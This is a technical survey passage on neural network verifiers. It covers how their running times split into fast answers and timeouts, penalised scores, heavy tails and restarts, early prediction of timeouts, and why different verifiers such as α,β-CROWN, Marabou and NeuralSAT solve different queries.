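A verifier's running times can fall into separate groups even on a benchmark it solves completely. On ACAS Xu, NeuralSAT took about 6 seconds for most violated queries and 18 to 22 seconds for most proofs, including about 6 seconds to start up. At least seven other queries took 65 to 114 seconds, and few fell between these groups. Five of the seven were violated. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all five in about half a second, excluding startup, so NeuralSAT's initial attack probably missed them.

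Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) found a wider gap in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*. They ran α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval on 11 benchmarks with a limit of 600 seconds per query. One benchmark, named after the verifier Marabou, has 500 queries on a CIFAR-10 network. Between 10 seconds and the limit, each verifier solved only 11 to 15 of them. α,β-CROWN had about 320 queries unsolved after 10 seconds, and it solved less than 5% of those in the remaining 590 seconds.

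The next table shows how much of α,β-CROWN's computing time went into queries it never solved. The last two columns are estimates from the published totals and assume that every unsolved query used its full 600 seconds.

| Benchmark | Queries | Unsolved | Time spent on unsolved queries | Mean time when solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected (5×100) | 960 | 10% | 49% | 67 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 703 | 12% | 92% | 7 s |
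| TinyImageNet | 500 | 16% | 90% | 13 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 28% | 94% | 16 s |
| Vision transformer | 500 | 50% | 99% | 5 s |
| Marabou | 500 | 61% | 99% | 11 s |

The MNIST network is an exception. On it, α,β-CROWN spent up to 240 seconds on a mixed-integer program before its usual branching, and many more queries had running times between the quick answers and the timeouts. The gap between the two therefore depends partly on the algorithm.

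### How benchmark designers shape the distribution

Benchmark designers often remove the easiest queries. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed queries that a single round of bounding could prove. They kept some queries with known counterexamples, about 18% of the set, to catch verifiers that report false proofs. For the vision transformers, they removed both kinds.

Other designers adjust the radius for each image. For the Oval21 benchmark, a binary search looks for a radius at which both an attack and a quick bounding method fail. For SRI ResNet, the search finds the smallest radius at which an attack succeeds, and the query uses 0.7 times that radius. Both rules avoid small radii, where proofs are easy, and large ones, where attacks succeed, so they favour the range around the critical radius, where timeouts are common.

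How a benchmark is built has a large effect on timeouts. Kaulen and colleagues built five of their benchmarks from the correctly classified images among the first 1,000 in a test set, and α,β-CROWN left between 0.1% and 19% of those queries unsolved. On the six benchmarks built by competition rules, it left 16% to 61% unsolved. Where a benchmark offered several networks or radii, they had also picked the setting with the most timeouts in earlier competitions.

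A test set can also have many queries with intermediate running times because they were selected that way. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019), for example, generated its test queries using binary search with an existing verifier and a one-hour limit. It classed queries as easy if that verifier solved them within 800 seconds, medium if it took up to 2,400 seconds, and hard if it took longer.

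Differences in which queries are selected can be mistaken for the effect of a longer time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 87.5% of the TinyImageNet queries in the competition within 100 seconds, but only 84.2% in the experiments by Kaulen and colleagues, with a limit of 600 seconds. Kaulen and colleagues had excluded queries for which an attack found a counterexample. Without the 38 violated queries in the competition set, α,β-CROWN proved 137 of the remaining 162, or 84.6%. The hardware and the version of the verifier differed, but the close match suggests that few of these queries need between 100 and 600 seconds.

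### Averages and penalised scores

The average of such a distribution may not be close to the running time of any query. Suppose that, with a limit of 600 seconds, verifier A solves 90 of 100 queries in 2 seconds each and times out on the other ten, while verifier B solves 95 but takes 60 seconds on each.

| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries solved | 90 | 95 |
| Median time | 2 s | 60 s |
| Mean over solved queries | 2 s | 60 s |
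| Mean, timeouts counted as 600 s | 61.8 s | 87 s |
| Mean, timeouts counted as 1,200 s (PAR2) | 121.8 s | 117 s |
| Mean, timeouts counted as 6,000 s (PAR10) | 601.8 s | 357 s |

No query took A close to 61.8 seconds, and the ten timeouts account for 97% of that average. If the limit were raised to an hour and neither verifier solved any more queries, A's mean would rise to 361.8 seconds and B's to 237, so the limit alone can reverse the ranking. A mean over only solved queries is also misleading, because a verifier can lower it by leaving hard queries unsolved.

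PAR stands for penalised average running time. PAR2 counts each timeout as twice the time limit, and PAR10 counts it as ten times. The factor is a convention for how heavily to weight unsolved queries, and in this example it determines which verifier ranks first.

The competition's score does not depend on speed within the limit. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then divide each verifier's points by the highest total on that benchmark, so A would score 94.7 and B 100. Plotting the share of queries solved against the time allowed, as *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) did with limits of one and two hours, shows the whole distribution up to the limit.

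### Heavy tails and restarts

*Bayes DistNet* (2020) defines a distribution of running times as heavy-tailed if its tail isn't exponentially bounded. If running times are exponentially distributed, the share of runs still unfinished falls by a constant factor every minute. In a typical heavy-tailed distribution, it falls by a constant factor only each time the elapsed time doubles, so a few runs last thousands of times longer than the median.

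Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and Nuno Crato described this behaviour in 1997 for programs that fill in partly completed Latin squares by backtracking, trying a value and undoing it if it leads to a contradiction. The programs broke ties between equally good choices at random. When Gomes and colleagues ran one program many times on the same puzzle, most runs were short, but a few were so long that the average running time kept jumping as they added more runs. Later work found the same pattern in satisfiability solvers.

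A common explanation is that a bad early choice sends the program into a large part of the search tree that contains no solution. As a simple model, suppose a run takes 1 step with probability 1/2, 4 steps with probability 1/4, 16 steps with probability 1/8, and so on. The chance that a run needs at least t steps is then 1/√t for t = 1, 4, 16 and so on. The average is

1/2 + 1 + 2 + 4 + ...,

which is infinite, although half of all runs finish after one step. A real search tree is finite, but a cap of about a million steps (4^10) still leaves an average of about 1,500.

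Restarting solves the problem in this model. If the program stops every run after t steps and starts again with new random choices, its average total time is

(average of the smaller of T and t) / (probability that T ≤ t),

where T is the length of a run without restarts. With t = 1 this is 1/(1/2), or 2 steps. For an exponential distribution, the formula gives the original average whatever the value of t, so restarts neither help nor hurt. *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (2022) proves that some restart time lowers the average for every long-tailed distribution that meets mild conditions. (Long-tailed distributions are a large class of heavy-tailed ones.)

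Choosing the best restart time requires knowing the running-time distribution. Michael Luby and colleagues devised a schedule that works reasonably well without that knowledge, with run lengths proportional to 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on. *Left Heavy Tails and the Effectiveness of the Policy and Value Networks* (2022) studies a planning program for the puzzle game Sokoban. There, the schedule cut the average time on heavy-tailed puzzles by orders of magnitude, though most of the puzzles in the training set were not heavy-tailed.

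### Does neural network verification have heavy tails?

No published study seems to have run a verifier many times on the same query and measured the distribution of running times. Li and Nguyen ran each query five times, which is far too few to show a tail.

The long running times in benchmark results come from differences between queries, which are separate from differences between runs of the same query. Suppose half the queries in a benchmark always take 1 step, a quarter always take 4, an eighth always take 16, and so on. Running times across the benchmark then have the same heavy-tailed distribution as in the model above, but restarts would only repeat work, because every run of a given query takes the same time. The many timeouts on the Marabou benchmark are therefore not evidence that restarts would help.

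Luck probably matters less in verification than in puzzle solving, at least for robust queries, because a proof of robustness has to close every branch, while a puzzle program can stop at the first solution it finds. The order of splits can still greatly change the size of the tree, so some randomness could help. On violated queries, a verifier may reach the branch with the counterexample early or late, much as in a puzzle.

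According to *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, NeuralSAT already restarts its search after, for example, 300 nodes or 50 seconds, and then splits neurons in a different order. The paper reports that restarts combined with clause learning, which stores conflicts for reuse, were effective. Clause learning can shorten a search by itself, so this result does not show that the running times had heavy tails.

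### What a time limit hides

A time limit cuts off the longest running times, which are needed to test for a heavy tail. If 61% of queries are unsolved after 600 seconds, those queries might all finish within 700 seconds or take centuries. Statisticians call such data censored, because each timeout gives only a lower bound on the true running time. Fitting a curve to the solved queries alone would make the tail look much lighter than it is.

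Censoring affects other measurements too. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) plots the depths of its search trees but gives no average depth for plots that include timeouts, because the timed-out searches' trees were still growing after three hours.

Rerunning timed-out queries with a longer limit, as Li and Nguyen did, reveals a little more of the distribution's tail. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients still alive when a study ends, can use timeouts without inventing a running time for them, but it can't describe the distribution beyond the longest limit.

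A timeout rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the time limit and the verifier. On applied benchmarks in the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN solved all 150 queries on malware classifiers and all 62 on networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts. It left 6 of 69 unsolved on networks that predict power flows in an electricity grid. The six-hour cap on each benchmark means that the time limits averaged at most 144, 348 and 313 seconds per query, respectively. In two of the 2026 research experiments mentioned earlier, α,β-CROWN timed out on 5% of queries on certified networks with a 1,000-second limit, and SYMPHONY timed out on 59% of queries with a one-hour limit.

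### Predicting a timeout during the run

Unsolved queries use most of the computing time, so identifying and stopping them early could save much of it. Kaulen and colleagues built a method that pauses the verifier every 10 seconds and estimates the probability that it will reach the 600-second limit without finishing. If this probability exceeds 99%, the method stops the run and reports "unknown".

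The estimate uses some features that stay fixed during the search:

- the margin on the original image
- the smallest margin that the initial attack found
- the bounds from the first rounds of bounding, before any branching
- the number of unstable neurons
- for VeriNet, the share of output constraints that the first linear program already settles

Other features track progress, including the number of subproblems created and bounded so far, the share already proved, the current bounds on the whole query and the depth of the search tree. For the two verifiers that process subproblems in batches on a graphics card, the method also counts the batches and times the latest one.

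A separate random forest makes the prediction at each 10-second checkpoint. Each forest consists of 200 decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Kaulen and colleagues trained separate forests for each verifier and benchmark. They used four fifths of the queries for training and the rest for testing, and rotated the parts so that every query was tested once. They simulated the early stops on recorded runs.

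On average, the method recognised 84% of timeouts and wrongly stopped 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. Both figures exclude queries solved in the first 10 seconds. Running time fell by 64% on average across benchmarks and verifiers. The total of the published times fell by more, 77%, from about 1,072 to 242 GPU hours, because the method saves most time where timeouts are common. Of the 13,348 queries solved without the method, 41 were not solved with it. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes a version of this work, reports the same 64% average reduction and 85% of timeouts recognised.

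Lowering the 99% threshold saves more time but loses more answers, as these figures for α,β-CROWN on CIFAR-100 show.

| Threshold for stopping | GPU hours | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|
| never stop early | 24.7 | 361 |
| 99% | 4.9 | 360 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 356 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 343 |

The savings do not account for the time spent collecting training data. Before the method can stop any run early, the verifier has to run on many queries from the same benchmark, for up to the full 600 seconds each. Training each forest then takes only about 0.16 seconds. The method is therefore most useful to someone who will verify many more queries on the same network.

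A fixed 10-second limit would be a simpler way to save time. On the Marabou benchmark, it would reduce α,β-CROWN's running time from 51.7 GPU hours to at most 1.4, but would lose 11 to 15 answers. The prediction method took 2.5 GPU hours and lost one answer. It did worse with VeriNet, where it lost eight answers and wrongly stopped 53% of the runs that would have succeeded after the first checkpoint. Few runs succeeded that late, so there were few examples to train the forests on.

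Predicting the exact running time is harder than predicting a timeout. Kaulen and colleagues predicted each query's running time once, 10 seconds into the run. For α,β-CROWN, the rank correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.95 on the 5×100 MNIST network, between 0.59 and 0.76 on most of the others, and negative on a large convolutional one, where only one query was solved after the first checkpoint. They concluded that the predictions did not generalise well enough to be useful. The shape of the running-time distribution helps to explain why timeouts are easier to predict. If most queries finish quickly or not at all, a program can recognise a timeout without knowing how long the few queries in between will take.

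### Which features carried the information

Kaulen and colleagues measured each feature's contribution to individual predictions and reran the method with one feature removed at a time. Features of the search tree mattered most for all three verifiers. For α,β-CROWN, these were the numbers of subproblems created and bounded, along with the current lower bound on the margin. Bounds computed before branching and the result of the attack mattered mainly at early checkpoints, but they were the most important features on the two fully connected MNIST networks, where α,β-CROWN used mixed-integer programming.

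Much of what makes a query hard can thus be seen only once the search has started. A loose initial bound indicates how much the bound must improve, but not how much each split will improve it. Tracking how the tree grows and how the lower bound changes measures the effect of splitting directly.

The number of unstable neurons contributed little. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that this is because it limits the depth of a complete search tree, which 600 seconds is too short to build. This fits the earlier evidence that the 2^U bound is a poor predictor of actual running times.

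This result is compatible with the MNIST experiment by Tjeng and colleagues, in which networks with more unstable neurons tended to take longer. That experiment compared averages between networks, while each forest here was trained only on queries about a single network, where the number of unstable neurons probably varies less. The initial bounds may also already reflect part of this number's effect, since unstable neurons make those bounds loose.

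## Why different verifiers solve different instances

One verifier may time out on a query that another settles within seconds. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, measured how often this happens. They ran eight exact verifiers on 79 image classifiers from the research literature, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10, with 100 images per network and nine perturbation radii from 0.004 to 0.04. Each query had a one-hour limit. Five verifiers each used a single CPU core, and three used a GPU. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

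All eight verifiers used their default settings, since most users would run them that way. In the annual competition, by contrast, developers see the benchmarks in advance and tune their verifiers to those benchmarks.

### No verifier was best everywhere

The table covers the ReLU networks without max-pooling at radius 0.012, with 2,500 queries per dataset. The "only one" columns count queries that no other verifier on the same type of processor solved.

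| Verifier | Processor | MNIST solved | Only one | CIFAR-10 solved | Only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 23 | 307 | 0 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 20 | 400 | 0 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 26 | 915 | 119 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 18 | 76 | 8 |
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 16 | 841 | 31 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 8 | 2,332 | 250 |
| β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 0 | 1,828 | 7 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 18 | 1,639 | 20 |

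The five CPU verifiers solved 1,913 MNIST queries between them, but only 42 were solved by all five. BaBSB solved the fewest MNIST queries, but it solved 23 that none of the other four CPU verifiers did. β-CROWN, whose algorithm is now part of α,β-CROWN, solved the most MNIST queries, but at least one of the other two GPU verifiers also solved each of them.

The ranking of verifiers also changed with the radius. On MNIST, Marabou was well behind most other CPU verifiers at small radii but matched or beat them at large ones. Across all nine radii, it solved 784 MNIST queries that no other CPU verifier solved.

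### Single best, virtual best and shares of credit

The single best verifier is the one with the best overall result on a set of queries. The virtual best verifier is an imaginary program that picks the fastest verifier for each query and spends no time on the choice. The gap between their results is the most you could gain by choosing a verifier for each query instead of using the single best one throughout.

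Suppose three verifiers try four queries with a limit of 100 seconds, and each timeout counts as 100 seconds.

| Verifier | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 | Solved | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 s | 20 s | 30 s | timeout | 3 | 160 s |
| B | 2 s | 4 s | timeout | timeout | 2 | 206 s |
| C | 50 s | timeout | timeout | 8 s | 2 | 258 s |
| Virtual best | 2 s | 4 s | 30 s | 8 s | 4 | 44 s |

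A is the single best verifier. A verifier's marginal contribution is the number of queries that only it solves. Only A solves query 3 and only C solves query 4, so A and C each have a marginal contribution of 1, and B has 0. B still helps the virtual best verifier, whose total time would rise from 44 to 68 seconds without B.

Marginal contributions can undervalue verifiers that solve the same queries. If A had an exact copy, both would have a marginal contribution of zero, even though removing both would leave the group solving fewer queries. The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this by averaging what each verifier adds when the group is built one verifier at a time, over all possible orders.

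| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 11/6 | 5/6 | 8/6 |

The averages add up to four, the number of solved queries, so A gets 46% of the credit, B 21% and C 33%. When the score is the number of solved queries, a simpler way to get the same result is to split the credit for each query equally among the verifiers that solved it, because each of them is equally likely to join first. B and C each solved two queries, but C gets more credit because it was the only verifier to solve query 4.

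In the experiment, β-CROWN had a Shapley share of 42% among the GPU verifiers on MNIST, although its marginal contribution was zero. Each of the four groups had a different single best verifier.

| Group | Single best | Solved | Virtual best | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, MNIST | VeriNet | 1,799 | 1,913 | 6.3% |
| CPU, CIFAR-10 | Neurify | 915 | 972 | 6.2% |
| GPU, MNIST | β-CROWN | 2,247 | 2,308 | 2.7% |
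| GPU, CIFAR-10 | BaDNB | 2,332 | 2,364 | 1.4% |

These gains are small, and much smaller than the loss from choosing the wrong verifier for a whole dataset. BaDNB was best on CIFAR-10 but solved barely half as many MNIST queries as β-CROWN.

### Networks a verifier cannot read

Many of the differences come from errors and unsupported networks rather than from how hard a query is. On CIFAR-10, each CPU verifier stopped with an error on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 queries, usually because it didn't support the network's structure or for an undefined reason. On MNIST, Neurify failed on 1,629 queries, about 1,000 of them because of errors. It accepts images stored as arrays with two or four dimensions, but many of the networks expect three. König and colleagues also attribute BaDNB's many failures on MNIST to unsupported networks or unspecified technical problems.

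Some of these errors may come from the common interface used to run the CPU verifiers. Whatever their cause, a query that only one verifier solved may be one that the others could not read.

### Possible causes and how far researchers have tested them

One possible reason that verifiers able to read the same network solve different instances is the trade-off between tight and fast bounds. Suppose one verifier takes 1 second to bound a subproblem, and another takes 0.01 seconds but produces looser bounds. If a query requires 1 subproblem with the tight bounds and 50 with the loose ones, the second verifier is faster, taking 0.5 seconds instead of 1. If it requires 10 subproblems with the tight bounds and 100,000 with the loose ones, the first is faster, taking 10 seconds instead of 1,000.

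Zhou and colleagues saw both outcomes within a single verifier when they tightened bounds on different benchmarks, which is good evidence that the trade-off exists. The comparison of eight verifiers can't show how much of their disagreement the trade-off explains, because the verifiers differ in many other ways.

Verifiers may also solve different instances because some split inputs and others split neurons. The evidence is indirect. In Li and Nguyen's tests, extra unstable neurons barely slowed α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu, and input splitting may explain why. The 79 networks are a poor test of input splitting because they all classify images and so have many inputs.

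König and colleagues partly tested the effect of processors. Renting a machine with a suitable graphics card cost 46.9 times as much per hour as a comparable CPU machine, so they cut the GPU verifiers' time limit by that factor, to about 77 seconds. Over all nine radii, each GPU verifier lost less than 5% of the queries it had solved on either dataset. Marabou, running on one core, still had the largest marginal contribution of all eight verifiers on MNIST. Faster hardware therefore can't explain all the differences, although they call the comparison only illustrative because it depends on rental prices.

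Giving nnenum 30 GB of memory instead of 3 GB reduced the number of MNIST queries it failed on only from 746 to 667, and timeouts replaced the memory errors.

The evidence is clearer for built-in attacks. If verifiers differ because some have better attacks, the differences should shrink or change when only proofs of robustness count. When only these proofs were counted on MNIST, VeriNet's share of all marginal contributions fell from 24% to about zero, while Marabou's rose from 44% to 61%. Nearly all the queries that only VeriNet solved must therefore have been violated. This fits its use of a gradient-based search for counterexamples.

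Most of the solved CIFAR-10 queries had counterexamples, so the ranking there depends largely on finding them. At radius 0.012 with the shorter time limit, MN-BaB solved 1,622 queries, but only 16 of its answers were proofs. BaDNB proved 86 and β-CROWN 61.

### Running several verifiers at once

A parallel portfolio runs several verifiers on the same query and stops when one of them has an answer. It gets close to the virtual best verifier without predicting anything, but it uses more processors. In the four-query example, A, B and C could each run for 33 seconds on their own core, for about the same total budget as A alone. Together they would solve all four queries in 132 core-seconds, whereas A uses 160 core-seconds and solves three.

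König and colleagues calculated the effect of splitting 3,600 seconds equally between two verifiers. On MNIST, VeriNet and nnenum together would solve 1,817 queries, compared with 1,799 for VeriNet alone with the full time. On CIFAR-10, Neurify alone solves 915 queries, while Neurify and VeriNet together would solve 963, close to the 972 that the virtual best CPU verifier solves.

*Auto-Verify* (Spek, 2023), a master's thesis at Leiden University, tested portfolios of α,β-CROWN, nnenum and Oval-BaB with default settings. α,β-CROWN was the best single verifier on all three benchmarks. In the table, "timeouts" includes errors.

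| Benchmark | Queries | α,β-CROWN, total time | Timeouts | Portfolio, total time | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,500 | 55,210 s | 99 | 36,929 s | 92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,300 | 168,240 s | 482 | 152,958 s | 430 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 32 | 6,213 s | 10 | 6,188 s | 10 |

The portfolio was 1.5 times as fast on MNIST but hardly faster on the smallest benchmark. Every run had a whole machine with 32 cores and two graphics cards. A single verifier may have left part of the machine idle, so the portfolio could save less computation than time.

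On MNIST, nnenum was the fastest member of the portfolio on 90% of the solved queries, yet it timed out on more queries than α,β-CROWN did. Part of its speed probably comes from a shorter startup time rather than faster verification. In the 2025 competition, nnenum took 0.9 seconds to start and α,β-CROWN took 6.0, a difference of 5.1 seconds. Their median times in Spek's test were 2.6 and 9.4 seconds, a difference of 6.8 seconds, which is not much larger.

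### Changing a solver's settings

The same verifier can also solve different instances under different settings. Gurobi, the solver used by the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, has many adjustable parameters, such as those controlling how it simplifies a problem before solving it. In a doctoral thesis at Leiden, König describes experiments that searched over 62 of these parameters. With one combination of settings, Gurobi solved one query 500 times as fast but timed out on another that it could solve with the default settings. No single combination significantly improved average performance.

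The experiments therefore used portfolios of up to four settings. An automatic search proposed candidate settings and scored each one, on every query, by the faster of its own time and the existing portfolio's time, so a candidate was not penalized for being slow on queries that another member already handled well. Each search took at least 192 hours.

The table shows results for two verifiers based on mixed-integer programming, MIPVerify (by Tjeng and colleagues) and Venus. "Robust" is an MNIST network trained for robustness, and "mnistnet" is one with ordinary training. The times are PAR10 averages over queries that at least one tested version solved. Default and portfolio had the same total processor time per query.

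| Verifier and network | Timeouts, default | Timeouts, portfolio | Time, default | Time, portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, robust | 17.66% | 14.96% | 20,117 s | 8,478 s |
| MIPVerify, mnistnet | 1.57% | 1.38% | 2,969 s | 1,844 s |
| Venus, robust | 9.76% | 6.10% | 6,534 s | 636 s |
| Venus, mnistnet | 1.63% | 0.58% | 1,975 s | 272 s |
| Venus, ACAS Xu | 1.75% | 1.17% | 1,314 s | 443 s |

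König reports a 4.7-fold improvement for MIPVerify on the robust network, comparing the portfolio with Gurobi's default settings on 32 cores. The default did better on a single core with the same total processor time, and the portfolio's improvement over that baseline is 2.4-fold. Most of this improvement comes from avoiding timeouts. The single-core default timed out on 378 queries that the portfolio solved, and these account for about 17,000 of the 20,117 seconds when each timeout is counted as ten times the time limit. The portfolio timed out on 108 queries that the single-core default solved.

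The gains for Venus can't be attributed to Gurobi's settings alone, because its portfolios also ran with Venus's own cutting planes (extra constraints that tighten the relaxation) switched off so that the search could adjust Gurobi's instead. On ACAS Xu, the number of timeouts differs by one query.

Spek ran a similar search on whole verifiers for 24 hours per benchmark, and the results were mostly worse than with default settings. On CIFAR-10, timeouts and errors rose from 430 to 808. The search had too little time to try each combination of settings on many queries, and a combination that worked on a few could fail on the rest. In a separate check on MNIST, randomly chosen settings made α,β-CROWN stop with an error 30% of the time.

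### Choosing one verifier per query

Per-instance selection tries to predict the best program or setting for each query and runs only that one. It needs less computation than a portfolio if the predictions are good. In another Leiden master's thesis, *Per-instance Algorithm Selection for MIP-based Neural Network Verification*, Kareem (2023) tried to choose among settings of a mixed-integer solver using features of the mixed-integer program. The features did not predict running times well enough to pick the best setting. Kaulen and colleagues later also found exact running times hard to predict, even after a search had begun.

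Excluding timeouts, the same features predicted with 98% accuracy whether a query was robust or violated. Such a prediction is not a proof, but it could be used to choose whether a verifier spends more time on attacks or on bounds. This may be a more promising use of the features than predicting running times, because much of the disagreement between verifiers on CIFAR-10 concerns counterexamples.

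### Do current verifiers still disagree?

Competition results suggest smaller differences between verifiers in which queries they solve than the experiment with 79 networks does. König and colleagues also analysed the 2022 competition, where β-CROWN was at least as good as the other GPU verifiers on almost every query. Marabou, which ran on CPUs, still solved several queries on convolutional networks that β-CROWN did not. The team thinks the competition results probably differ from the experiment's because the competition's robustness benchmarks had only 17 networks. Tuning by developers may also have contributed.

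In 2025 α,β-CROWN was even further ahead. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it scored 1,600 points in the main track under the rule that allowed for small rounding errors. This is the maximum for 16 benchmarks, so no other verifier scored higher on any of them. It left 124 queries unsolved, so even choosing the best participant for each query could have solved at most 4.8% more.

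Even if one verifier has the top score on every benchmark, another may solve queries that it cannot, possibly including some of those 124. But there are reasons to expect fewer such differences than before. The organisers note that the best verifiers seem to be converging on one design, branch-and-bound with linear bounds computed on graphics cards. The leading programs also combine several methods, which gives them some of the benefits of a portfolio of verifiers, although in the competition the developers often choose the settings for each benchmark.

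Verifiers still differ on less familiar queries. For example, NeuralSAT proved more of the queries that Troxell and colleagues built with known critical radii than α,β-CROWN did.

### Hardness for one verifier and hardness for all

Part of what researchers call a query's hardness therefore belongs to the pairing of that query with a verifier. The counts for the GPU verifiers on MNIST give a rough idea of how large this part can be. They imply that β-CROWN and MN-BaB both solved 2,050 of the 2,500 queries at radius 0.012, that exactly one of them solved 250, and that neither solved 200. Someone who used only MN-BaB would have found 397 queries too hard, but β-CROWN solved 197 of them. (Some of these failures may have been errors.)

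Because different verifiers solve different queries, a benchmark that defines hard queries by verifier A's timeouts will contain many that suit A badly, along with those that are hard for every verifier. A new verifier can then look like a large improvement on A even if it is no better on average, because the benchmark leaves out the queries on which A was faster. A fairer selection would keep a query only if several different verifiers were slow on it, and would leave out failures caused by errors.
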